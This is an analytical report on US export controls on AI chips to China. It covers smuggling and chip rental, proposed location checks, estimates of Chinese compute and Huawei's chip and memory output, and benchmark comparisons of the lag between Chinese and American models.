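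Sellers are supposed to check their customers, and some of these checks have been weak. Epoch AI cites a report about a broker who arranged a $120 million order for a Chinese appliance maker. The order was so big that Nvidia's staff had to inspect the site, but they were there to check that the equipment worked. Sellers earn money from each order, so they have limited reason to look for grounds to refuse one. CNAS proposes that exporters notify BIS whenever a controlled chip changes hands abroad, which would let officials compare what a company bought with what it still has. Nvidia made this type of check when it counted Megaspeed's equipment, and the missing 50,000 chips are known about only because of that count.

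Other governments have begun to help enforce the controls. Malaysia has required permits for shipments of American AI chips since 2025. In June 2026, its customs officers at Kuala Lumpur's airport seized 72 servers worth 16.7 million Singapore dollars that the shipper had declared as computer components (The Straits Times, *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*, 2026). Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes another false declaration in October. The two shipments together were worth about $25 million, while the gap between Chinese and Malaysian trade records averaged $1.6 billion a year in 2024 and 2025.

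### Checking where a chip is

The location software that CNAS proposes could work by timing a signal. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip returns an answer signed with a secret key that no other device has. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Southernmost China is almost 1,900 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so a chip that answers a server there that quickly must be outside China.

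A slow answer proves much less, because an ordinary network delay looks the same as distance. Owners of chips already in China could refuse to install the software. But BIS would learn from a refusal or a long silence which chips to look for and who had exported them, which it now often learns only years later. The method would fail if someone extracted a chip's secret key and answered from another device, so its value depends on how well Nvidia protects the keys.

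According to CNAS, BIS could introduce location checks without a new law by making them a condition of export licences. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make them compulsory. The defence bill of December 2026 would also require chip tracking. Location checks and tracking would do little to stop Chinese companies from renting chips in a country such as Malaysia, because they would correctly show that the chips are there.

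## How large the shortfall is and whether Chinese factories can fill it

Chinese firms use chips designed at home as well as chips they buy, smuggle or rent from abroad. The size of the shortfall depends on the total supply, and how long the shortfall lasts depends on how fast Chinese factories can add to that supply.

### China's compute at the end of 2025

In April 2026 ChinaTalk added up its median estimates for the four sources, in H100e:

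460,000 bought legally + 452,000 smuggled + 904,000 made by Chinese companies + 1,026,000 rented abroad = 2,842,000

ChinaTalk compares this with about 20 million H100e worldwide, which gives Chinese firms about 14 percent. The ends of its range, 1.8 and 4.8 million, are the sums of the four lowest figures and the four highest. The true total would be at either end only if all four estimates were wrong in the same direction. If their errors are unrelated, the range shrinks to roughly 2.2 to 4 million. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* gives a range of 2.5 to 2.8 million, which is much too narrow for data this poor.

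| What the total includes | H100e | Share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Four medians from ChinaTalk | 2.84 million | 14 percent |
| Same, with the smuggling median from Epoch AI (660,000) | 3.05 million | 15 percent |
| Same, with its low figure for smuggling (290,000) | 2.68 million | 13 percent |
| Same, with its high figure for smuggling (1.6 million) | 3.99 million | 20 percent |
| First row without rented chips | 1.82 million | 9 percent |

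Using the higher median for smuggling adds only 208,000 H100e to the total, whereas excluding chips that Chinese firms rent rather than own cuts it by more than a third.

Other published shares are lower because they leave chips out. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* gives Chinese companies just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but it omits rented and smuggled chips and every Chinese designer except Huawei. With the same omissions, ChinaTalk's figures come to 1.16 million H100e, or 6 percent. This agreement is expected because ChinaTalk took many of its numbers from Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives newer figures, from October 2026, with about 10 percent of AI compute since 2022 ending up in China, including the chips China makes itself, and 72 percent in the United States.

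A Chinese official's speech offers a more independent check. A ChinaTalk reader pointed out that the official put China's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (one petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second). Chinese statistics usually count 16-bit operations, and an H100 performs about 0.99 petaflops of those. If the official's figure also counts 16-bit operations, China had about 1.6 million H100e at home, not far from ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million.

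Not all of these chips are useful to a leading laboratory. ChinaTalk's *China's Weird Chip Surplus, Explained* describes companies and local governments that rushed to buy chips and put them in scattered data centres, some in places without customers. Huawei's large site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia holds about 81,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee.

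### Counting the work instead of the chips

ChinaTalk also published a second estimate, by another author, that starts from what Chinese AI systems do. The two authors compared results only after they had finished, and both had arrived at about 2.8 million. The second calculation has four steps:

1. Serving all users, from chatbots to recommendation systems and surveillance, keeps about 237,000 H100e running around the clock.
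2. Chips that serve users are busy about 55 percent of the time, so the work needs 431,000 of them.
3. Training takes about 298 million chip-hours a year. At 2,336 usable hours per chip, that needs another 128,000.
4. The sum is about 558,000. Only a fifth of all the chips China has bought are in use at a given moment, so the total is 558,000 ÷ 0.2, or 2.8 million.

The match is less impressive than it looks, because the last step multiplies the result by five, on the assumption that 20 percent of the chips are in use. At 10 percent the estimate would be 5.6 million, and at 30 percent it would be 1.9 million.

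The last step also seems to count idle time twice, because the 558,000 already includes chips waiting for work. Only about 271,000 are running at any moment: 237,000 that serve users and an average of 34,000 that train models. Dividing 271,000 by a fifth gives about 1.4 million, half the supply estimate. For the two methods to agree, only about 10 percent of Chinese chips could be working at any moment, which is the bottom of ChinaTalk's range. Either many Chinese chips are idle or the supply estimate is too high.

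### How far behind the controls have left China

The computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. In the third quarter of 2026 Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the TPU chips it supplies to Google, equal to 2 million H100e. That is about 70 percent of the computing power Chinese firms had accumulated from every source by the end of 2025.

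Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce about 23 million H100 equivalents in 2026 and Huawei 880,000 (updated in September 2026). Chinese firms would need 3.3 million to match 14 percent of Nvidia's output alone. Huawei's chips would cover little more than a quarter of that, so imports, smuggling and rental would have to supply most of the rest.

China's old market share is a starting point for guessing how much compute it would have had without the controls. Nvidia told investors in 2023 that China had historically provided 20 to 25 percent of its data-centre revenue. The same share of 20 million H100e would be 4 to 5 million. Subtracting the 2.8 million that Chinese firms could use leaves a shortfall of 1.2 to 2.2 million, or 29 to 43 percent.

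That is probably too high. American cloud companies have raised their spending on AI enormously since 2022, and Alibaba and Tencent would have struggled to keep pace even if they could have bought any chip. If China's share would have fallen to 17 percent anyway, the shortfall is about 560,000 H100e. If it would have fallen to 14 percent, there is no shortfall. These estimates cover only the chips in use at the end of 2025. The shortfall has probably grown in 2026, because Huawei is running out of the stockpiled foreign parts it uses in many of its chips, and American companies are buying chips at a faster rate.

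### Printing the circuits

SMIC has no extreme-ultraviolet machines, so it has to use older deep-ultraviolet ones. Their light has too long a wavelength to print the finest lines in one exposure, so SMIC exposes the same layer several times with shifted patterns. Each extra exposure takes machine time and adds a chance of misalignment. According to Epoch AI, SMIC's best mass-production process fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin chips fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep that twofold advantage through 2030.

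China is trying to build its own extreme-ultraviolet machine. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites reports that former ASML engineers have built one in a Shenzhen laboratory, with parts from older ASML machines. Epoch AI does not expect such efforts to produce usable machines until after 2030.

SMIC also has to throw away many of the dies it prints. The share that works is called the yield. If defects fall at random on a wafer, the disc of silicon from which a factory cuts its dies, then

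yield = e^(−*D* × *A*)

where *D* is the number of defects per square centimetre and *A* is the area of the die. SMIC does not publish its yields. Epoch AI assumes, as an illustration, that 70 percent of the dies for a 137-square-millimetre Huawei phone chip work. That implies 0.26 defects per square centimetre, from which the other rows follow:

| Die | Area (mm²) | Yield | Working dies per wafer |
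|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin phone chip | 137 | 70 percent | 320 |
| Ascend 950 | 400 | 35 percent | 50 |
| Ascend 910C | 665 | 18 percent | 14 |

Huawei's AI chips each contain two such dies, so a wafer provides enough for 7 of the 910C, Huawei's main chip in 2025, or 25 of its successor, the 950. Each 950 counts as 0.5 H100e, against about 0.77 for the 910C, but a wafer of 950s still provides more than twice the compute. Real yields are probably higher, because chip companies can switch off a faulty part of a die and sell the rest.

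Even with such poor yields, SMIC can print enough dies. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis, conservatively puts SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026. (Dylan Patel, its first author, is not the podcaster who interviewed Huang.) At the yields in the table, 20,000 wafers a month would provide enough dies for 6 million Ascend 950s a year. Huawei makes far fewer because it lacks the memory for them.

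### High-bandwidth memory

To make HBM, a manufacturer thins memory dies, stacks eight or more of them on a base die that routes the signals, and connects the layers through tiny vertical holes. ChinaTalk's *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* finds a different obstacle in each of the memory dies, the base die and the packaging. Each added layer also lowers the share of stacks that work. If each layer has a 95 percent chance of working after assembly, 66 percent of eight-layer stacks will work. At 90 percent per layer, only 43 percent will.

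CXMT, China's leading memory maker, produces plenty of ordinary memory but little HBM. Its total capacity grew from 100,000 wafers a month at the start of 2024 to 290,000 at the end of 2025, according to CRN Asia's *China's memory makers are playing a long game and it's working*. It used about 5,000 of those 290,000 wafers for HBM. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to use 30,000 wafers a month for HBM by the end of 2026, 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI uses these figures in its own forecasts.

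The plan has started late. In October 2025, DIGITIMES's *CXMT, Huawei align on HBM3 ahead of China's 2026 AI memory leap* reported that CXMT had delivered samples of HBM3, the generation in Nvidia's H100, and planned mass production for 2026. TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) attributed delays to technical barriers and pressure to use Chinese suppliers. Later, Wccftech's *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* reported that CXMT had aimed to launch in the first half of 2026 but had placed no orders for mass production. By late November, no Chinese company was making HBM in volume, according to Downing's *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (2026). Huawei was nevertheless shipping chips with Huawei-branded HBM and had not said who made the memory.

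The shortage has raised prices. In September, China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) reported that Huawei had raised its quoted price for the 950DT, the version of the Ascend 950 with HBM, by 20 to 50 percent in two months, to more than $37,000. Epoch AI had assumed a price of $20,000, at which Nvidia's B300 offers 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar as the 950DT. At the reported price, the B300 offers about six times as much.

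### Huawei's foreign parts

Huawei's chips are only partly made in China. They account for 701,000 of the 904,000 H100e in ChinaTalk's count of Chinese chips. That count includes 600,000 Ascend 910Bs, with one die each, and 650,000 910Cs, with two each, which together needed 1.9 million dies. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC, in violation of the controls. The order was worth about $500 million and went through Sophgo, which Epoch AI describes as a shell company. SMIC also made some of the dies, but TSMC's alone could have supplied every Ascend in ChinaTalk's estimate.

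Most of the memory was Korean. BIS announced controls on HBM on 2 December 2024 but did not require full compliance until 31 December. Patel and colleagues calculate that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in that month, out of 13 million that Chinese buyers accumulated in all. A 910C uses eight stacks, so that month's shipments were enough for about 875,000 chips, slightly more than Huawei made in all of 2025. The buyers had expected the rule because American officials and the press had discussed it for months.

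### Huawei's output and the forecasts

During 2025, estimates of how many chips Huawei would make that year differed fourfold. In June Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* gave a reported target of 400,000. Patel and colleagues forecast 805,000. Later figures support that forecast, with the market researcher IDC counting 812,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%*. For 2026, DIGITIMES expects Chinese companies to ship 2.12 million high-end AI chips, more than half of them from Huawei.

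| Year | Ascend chips | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 507,000 | Patel and colleagues |
| 2025 | 200,000 at most | Kessler |
| 2025 | 805,000 | Patel and colleagues |
| 2025 | 812,000 | IDC |
| 2025 | 800,000 | Epoch AI |
| 2026 | 250,000–300,000, with Chinese HBM only | Patel and colleagues |
| 2026 | More than 1.06 million | DIGITIMES |
| 2026 | 1.5 million | Epoch AI |

The 200,000 to 300,000 chips that McGuire gave for 2025, and credited to SemiAnalysis, resemble that firm's forecast for 2026. Patel and colleagues expected output to fall that low once the foreign memory ran out, and doubted that Huawei could reach even a million without more of it. Epoch AI's breakdown of 2026 shows why output seems to have risen instead:

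| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, not HBM | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM from stock, or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

SemiAnalysis was nearly right about the supply of Chinese HBM, which in Epoch AI's model is enough for 240,000 chips. But it didn't foresee that Huawei would redesign its chips to use lower-bandwidth memory, which SemiAnalysis had dismissed as unsuitable for leading models. Huawei's 950PR has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C and was meant mainly for reading users' prompts, which takes a lot of arithmetic for each byte of memory read. SemiAnalysis also underestimated how long the stock of foreign memory would last.

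Epoch AI's figure may be wrong if Downing is right that no Chinese company makes HBM in volume. In that case, either Huawei will finish fewer than 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM this year, or more of its memory is foreign than Epoch AI assumes.

*Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that in September Huawei admitted it could not meet demand, but brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by three quarters. The 960 should roughly equal the H200 in 8-bit arithmetic. McGuire expected nothing to match the H200 before the end of 2027, so that part of his forecast will be wrong if Huawei keeps to the new date. However, a better chip will not increase the supply of memory.

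Epoch AI forecasts that in 2028 Huawei will make about 1 million H100e if it has only Chinese HBM, while Nvidia will make nearly 100 million. Smuggling in ten times as much HBM as China supplies would cost over $40 billion and raise Huawei's output to only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. McGuire similarly calculates that three million H200s would give China more compute than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. But he overstates the gap when he writes that Huawei would still make less than half as much as Nvidia if it increased production a hundredfold by 2027. A hundred times Huawei's 2025 output is about 55 million H100e, more than half of what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia even in 2028.

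### Have the controls sped up substitution?

CSIS argues that the controls' main effect has been to speed up China's replacement of foreign chips. Beijing had pressed companies for decades to buy Chinese chips, but they mostly preferred better foreign ones. The controls gave those companies their own reason to switch, because they might lose a foreign supplier at any time.

The best evidence for this comes from chipmaking equipment. Chinese toolmakers had only 10 to 15 percent of their home market before the controls, despite state support since 2014, but their share reached 25 percent in 2024 and 35 percent in 2025. Subsidies alone cannot easily explain such a late and rapid rise. CSIS notes that the gains probably came mostly from tools for older kinds of chips, so they are weaker evidence about AI chips. CSIS also points to a 9.8 percent fall in Chinese chip output in 2022, but the controls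 began that October, too late to explain much of the decline.

For AI chips, the usual evidence is market share. CSIS cites a projection by TrendForce, a Taiwanese research firm, that Chinese suppliers would have 50 percent of the Chinese market in 2026. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports that by June TrendForce expected 56 percent, plus 23 percent for chips that Chinese internet companies design for themselves. That would leave foreign companies 21 percent, down from 34 percent in 2025. IDC gives foreign companies 59 percent for 2025, so TrendForce and IDC must be measuring different things.

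Market share is a poor measure of how well Chinese chips are replacing imports, because it rises when imports fall, even if Chinese factories make no more chips. IDC counted 4 million AI chips delivered in China in 2025, of which 1.65 million were Chinese. If foreign deliveries had been half as large and Chinese output the same, the Chinese share would have been 58 percent instead of 41, but China would have had over a million fewer chips.

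Chinese output has also grown in absolute terms, and Huawei's roughly tripled between 2024 and 2026. But the controls are only partly responsible for this growth. China has put an estimated $150 billion of public money into its chip industry since 2014. It aimed to supply 70 percent of its own chips by the end of 2025 but reached only about 30 percent, so money alone was not enough. Partly in response to the controls, Beijing has also discouraged purchases of American chips, and in 2024 it reportedly told telecom companies to remove foreign chips from their networks by 2027.

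The ban on Nvidia's best chips sends more customers to Huawei. In its *Server Market Bulletin* (2026), TrendForce expected limits on the H200 to push ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent further towards Chinese chips. But Huawei can't make more chips for new customers this year because memory is short. Instead, these customers bid up the price, as the September increases show, and Huawei can spend the extra revenue on factories that will matter in a few years.

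The controls on HBM and equipment reduce Chinese output. Patel and colleagues estimate that with enough HBM Huawei would have made 1.175 million Ascends in 2025 instead of 805,000, and more than 5 million in 2026. The 2026 figure is hard to believe, since 5 million 910Cs would need 40 million stacks of HBM, three times China's stockpile, and Huawei would have had to outbid Nvidia for them. But even the 2025 figure implies a loss of 370,000 chips in one year. Any extra chips that China made in 2025 because of the ban on Nvidia had to use the same limited supply of memory. Together, the controls have probably reduced Chinese production of AI chips so far, while strengthening the incentive to expand it later.

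### The supercomputer ban of 2015

Critics of the controls cite an older case. In February 2015 BIS put four Chinese supercomputing institutions on the Entity List because it believed their machines were used for nuclear weapons research. Intel could then no longer supply the processors for an upgrade of Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest supercomputer. In June 2016 China unveiled the Sunway TaihuLight, which ran on 40,960 Chinese-designed processors. It performed 93 quadrillion operations a second on the standard test, nearly three times as many as Tianhe-2, and remained the world's fastest supercomputer for two years.

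The ban can't have caused all of that. Sixteen months is too short to design a processor and build such a machine, and an earlier Chinese supercomputer had run on Sunway processors since 2011. Tianhe-2 is a better guide to the ban's effect. Its owners replaced the Intel parts with an accelerator that a Chinese military university had designed, but they finished the upgrade, planned for 2015, only around the end of 2017. The ban seems to have delayed the upgrade by two years or more and left China with a new chip of its own.

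TaihuLight also had slow memory. In 2016 it was slower than the older Tianhe-2 on a second test that depends heavily on moving data. Huawei made a similar compromise on memory ten years later with the 950PR.

The precedent applies best to chip design, where Chinese engineers were and are very capable, and poorly to manufacturing. The TaihuLight supercomputer needed 41,000 processors, which a government can afford at almost any yield, while Huawei hopes to sell 1.5 million AI chips in a year. In 2015 the United States restricted what Intel could sell to a few laboratories, but it did not try to stop Chinese factories in general from buying the machines and memory needed to make a substitute.

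### How long each control can last

A ban on selling chips to China loses its effect once Chinese factories can supply Chinese buyers. How soon that happens depends largely on the controls on memory and equipment, which are likely to weaken at different rates.

The memory control will probably weaken first. Epoch AI splits the gap between Nvidia's output and what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM into two factors:

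output gap = gap in usable HBM × gap in compute per gigabyte of HBM

In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese chipmakers and gets 2.7 times as much compute from each gigabyte, so the gap is nearly 200-fold. Epoch AI expects it to narrow to about 100-fold by 2028. Nvidia's lead in memory will shrink to 11-fold as CXMT catches up, but its lead in compute per gigabyte will grow to 9-fold, partly because SMIC still lacks the machines to print circuits as fine as TSMC's. The constraint therefore moves from memory to lithography, where China has made the least progress.

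Equipment controls have weaknesses too. According to Patel and colleagues, Japan and the Netherlands often take six months to match a new American rule, which gives Chinese factories time to stockpile machines, and they never match some rules. ASML could still sell China a deep-ultraviolet model, the NXT:1980, that is good enough for SMIC's 7-nanometre process. CXMT was not on the Entity List in September 2025 and had stockpiled tools in case it was added.

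Huawei also hopes to get around the limit on density by stacking two layers of circuits. Export controls don't cover most of the machines that bond the layers. China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch company that makes some of these machines, rose from 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the fourth quarter. But stacking lowers already poor yields, because both dies have to work. With the defect rate assumed above, two phone-sized dies would both work 49 percent of the time, and two dies of 800 square millimetres less than 2 percent of the time. Huawei plans to stack phone chips for several years before it tries the method on an Ascend in 2030.

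How soon Chinese factories can satisfy Chinese demand depends on how fast that demand grows. In ChinaTalk's slowest scenario, the use of AI models in China doubles in 2026, which would require about 1.2 million more H100e after correcting for double-counted idle chips. Huawei's 880,000 and perhaps 200,000 from other Chinese designers would nearly cover that. If use grows fivefold, as ChinaTalk says it has worldwide, China would need about 4.7 million more, and the same supply would cover less than a quarter of it.

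Much of the 2026 output also depends on foreign memory that Huawei can't easily replace, so 2027 will be harder for the company. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would add about a million H100e a year by 2028, which is less than the low end of the shortfall that had built up by 2025 (roughly 1.2 to 2.2 million). Under very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030. The ban on selling chips should therefore keep its effect until about 2028 and could lose much of it by 2030, unless Chinese demand grows as fast as supply. The lithography controls would probably still be effective then, and Chinese chips would need more silicon and electricity than American ones to do the same work.

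## Whether less computing power has meant weaker AI

The best Chinese models usually trail the best American ones by four to nine months, according to the more careful measurements. Chinese developers also have far less compute, but export controls account for only part of that shortage, and other factors also affect the gap between the models.

### Measuring the gap

The US government's estimate comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which, like BIS, is part of the Commerce Department. In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It concluded that V4 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier (CAISI 2026).

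CAISI combined the nine results with item response theory, a method that examiners developed for comparing students. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, chosen so that the following formula fits the observed results as well as possible:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

On CAISI's scale, a model solves half of the tasks whose difficulty equals its ability, and each additional 400 points of ability multiplies its odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5, the best American model in the test, scored 1,260 and V4 scored 800. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve 93 percent of the tasks that V4 has an even chance of solving.

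The gap varied a lot between subjects. V4 scored 96 or 97 percent on three mathematics contests, almost level with GPT-5.5. It scored 46 percent on abstract puzzles, compared with 79 for GPT-5.5, and 44 percent on rewriting programs in another language, compared with 78. CAISI used non-public questions for both these tests, so developers could not easily have trained on them. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 appeared only about two months behind.

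CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, which makes its figure more trustworthy than DeepSeek's. But it weighted the five fields equally, and giving mathematics more weight would have narrowed the gap.

Epoch AI uses a similar statistical method on a larger collection of benchmarks. For each day since 2023, it calculates how much earlier the best American model was at the level of the best Chinese model. It finds that the gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. The longest gap ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first beat GPT-4.

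Those data end in December 2025. For January to May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were four months behind the best closed ones. This estimate used a more lenient rule, counting an open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of statistical resamplings, so it does not necessarily show rapid catching up. If the open model must score higher than the closed one, the lag is six months. On the same index, Kimi K2.6, from the Beijing company Moonshot, passed GPT-5 in April 2026, eight months after GPT-5's release, which agrees well with CAISI's estimate.

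Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, by contrast, called the gap effectively closed, putting it at 2.7 percent on a leaderboard of users' preferences. Users of such leaderboards compare two anonymous answers to the same request and vote for the better one. The organisers turn the votes into ratings like those of chess players, in which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one.

The difference between two models' ratings indicates how often users would prefer one model's work to the other's. Expressing that difference as a percentage means little, because the ratings' zero point is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every model would shrink the percentage without changing any votes. In July 2026 Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, scored 1,679 on a leaderboard for designing web pages and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 1,631, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5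 in frontend code*. K3's lead of 48 points, or 2.9 percent, implies that users would prefer its work 57 percent of the time.

Stanford's figure is therefore good evidence that many users would hardly notice the difference. It is much weaker evidence about the hardest tasks, because most people ask for things both models can do. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a record-low gap of about 3 percent in October, which is just as hard to interpret without knowing the scale.

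### Kimi K3 and the models after it

The Chinese model Kimi K3 made the disagreement much sharper. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reported that analysts had not expected a Chinese model this strong until early 2027, and Axios headlined its article *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) put K3 within three points of Fable 5 on its general index, at about a third of the cost per task.

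K3 did much worse on difficult mathematics and hacking. On the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-grade problems, it scored about 39 percent, while some American models came close to 90. British and American government testers also had K3 attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5 (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In a separate test of 41 browser flaws, K3 never gained full control of the program, but the best American models did with about 20 of the flaws.

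The lag in months also depends on the choice of index. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) put K3 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on Artificial Analysis's index but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch AI's. Agent work and short programming tasks, at which K3 is strong, made up 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis index.

The range of 4.4 to 5.3 months is too narrow because it leaves out the uncertainty in K3's score. The estimate from scaling01 was 155.5, with a 90 percent range of 153.9 to 158.2. The best released American models reached 153.9 in December 2025 and 158.2 in April 2026, so K3 could have been three to seven months behind.

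These figures measure how long ago American models reached K3's level. China may take longer than that to reach today's American level. Based on the trends of the two fastest-improving Chinese developers, scaling01 projected that they would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview at the end of December 2026, almost nine months after its release. The national trend pointed to March 2027.

Later Chinese models have not repeated K3's success. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max scored 56 on Artificial Analysis's index, against K3's 57 (The Decoder's *Qwen3.8 Max catches Claude Opus 4.8 but Kimi K3 still scores higher*). In November Alibaba released Qwen4-Max and said it beat Claude Fable 5.1 on coding tests (Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026)). Anthropic had already released Fable 5.2, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra within days.

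On 8 December, American companies held all of the top ten places on Artificial Analysis's index, according to *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article in the Chinese business publication Huxiu. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, scored 47, while Fable 5.2 scored 65. In January the gap had been four points.

Much of that change comes from a new version of the index, which gives non-public questions 60 percent of the weight. K3 scored 57 in July, but no Chinese model now scores above 47, so K3's score must have fallen by at least ten points even though the model itself did not get worse. The most recent widening of the gap is more informative. Huxiu reports that in little more than a month the best American score rose by seven points and the best Chinese score by one, widening the gap from 12 points to 18. But this is a short period, and one good Chinese release could reverse part of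 the increase.

A newer benchmark also shows a large American lead. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, gave models 206 expert tasks in fields such as chip design, biology and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 19.3 percent and Fable 5.2 scored 16.4, although both lost points by refusing some tasks for safety reasons. The best model from any other company was one of Google's, at 10.9 percent, so every Chinese model scored lower. The benchmark dates only from November, so its scores can't yet be converted into months of lag. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts China's possible lag at up to nine months.

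| Measure | Period or model | Chinese lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, index of many benchmarks | 2023 to 2025 | 7 on average (4 to 14) |
| CAISI, nine benchmarks | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 |
| DeepSeek's own choice of benchmarks | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 2 |
| Epoch AI, open-weight against closed models | January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 on a stricter rule |
| scaling01, from Epoch AI's index | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 |
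| scaling01, from Artificial Analysis's index | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 |

### From a compute deficit to a time lag

The formula that turned Anthropic's compute advantage into a delay counted only hardware. A fuller version uses effective compute, which also counts better algorithms, since a method that halves the work has the same effect as twice as many chips. Suppose the leader has *D* times as much compute as the follower, and the leader's effective compute grows by a factor *g* each year. The leader was at the follower's present level *t* years ago, where *g*^*t* = *D*. Therefore

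lag in years = ln(*D*) ÷ ln(*g*)

By McGuire's figure, the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.2-fold a year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, a 2.8-fold efficiency gain each year. Multiplying the two rates gives roughly twelvefold annual growth in effective compute.

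| Compute deficit | Lag if only hardware grows (4.2-fold a year) | Lag with better algorithms too (12-fold a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 12 months | 7 months |
| 7-fold | 16 months | 9 months |
| 8-fold | 17 months | 10 months |
| 11-fold | 20 months | 12 months |
| 36-fold | 30 months | 17 months |

Counting better algorithms as well as growth in computing power reduces the lag implied by Anthropic's elevenfold computing advantage from 20 months to about 12. The follower is no better off, because models improve more in each of those months.

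About 72 percent of the world's AI compute is in the United States and 10 percent is in China. For that sevenfold gap, the formula predicts a lag of nine months, close to the eight that CAISI measured. The agreement supports the view that compute matters a great deal, but it may be partly luck, because the formula works less well for individual developers. For example, Huxiu cites an estimate that a leading American laboratory has more than 36 times DeepSeek's compute, for which the formula predicts a lag of 17 months.

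Training runs show a similar discrepancy. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took about 16 times as much training compute as DeepSeek-V3.2, though it calls the GPT-5 figure speculative. The formula would put V3.2 at least 13 months behind, but on Epoch AI's newer scores it was four to eight months behind at its December 2025 release, depending on whether near-ties count. DeepSeek evidently had advantages that the formula doesn't account for.

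The formula also allows a rough estimate of how much of the lag the controls caused. If they left Chinese firms 29 to 43 percent short of compute at the end of 2025, those firms would have had 1.4 to 1.8 times as much without them. At twelvefold growth, that difference accounts for only two to three months of the lag. Chinese firms have about 14 percent of the world's compute by ChinaTalk's total, which includes chips rented abroad. If they would have had only 17 percent without the controls, the difference accounts for less than one month. The controls therefore probably caused less than half of the measured gap through the end of 2025. Their effect should be larger for 2026 because the shortfall has probably grown.

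The formula leaves out several things that could change this result. A country can concentrate its chips in one laboratory, whose compute shortage would then be much smaller than the national total suggests. Laboratories also use compute to discover better algorithms, so one with less compute may fall behind in methods too, making the true lag longer. Release dates add further error. Anthropic's staff were using a version of Mythos Preview by late February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it, and tests of public models can't detect such a lead.

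### Why efficiency helps both sides

Better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips, which is often cited as proof that chip controls can't work. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown examined this argument in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) and described two effects of a gain in efficiency. The "access effect" lets more developers reach a given level of performance, and the "performance effect" lets each developer get more from the compute it already has. The developers with the most compute can use the same gain to reach new capabilities first.

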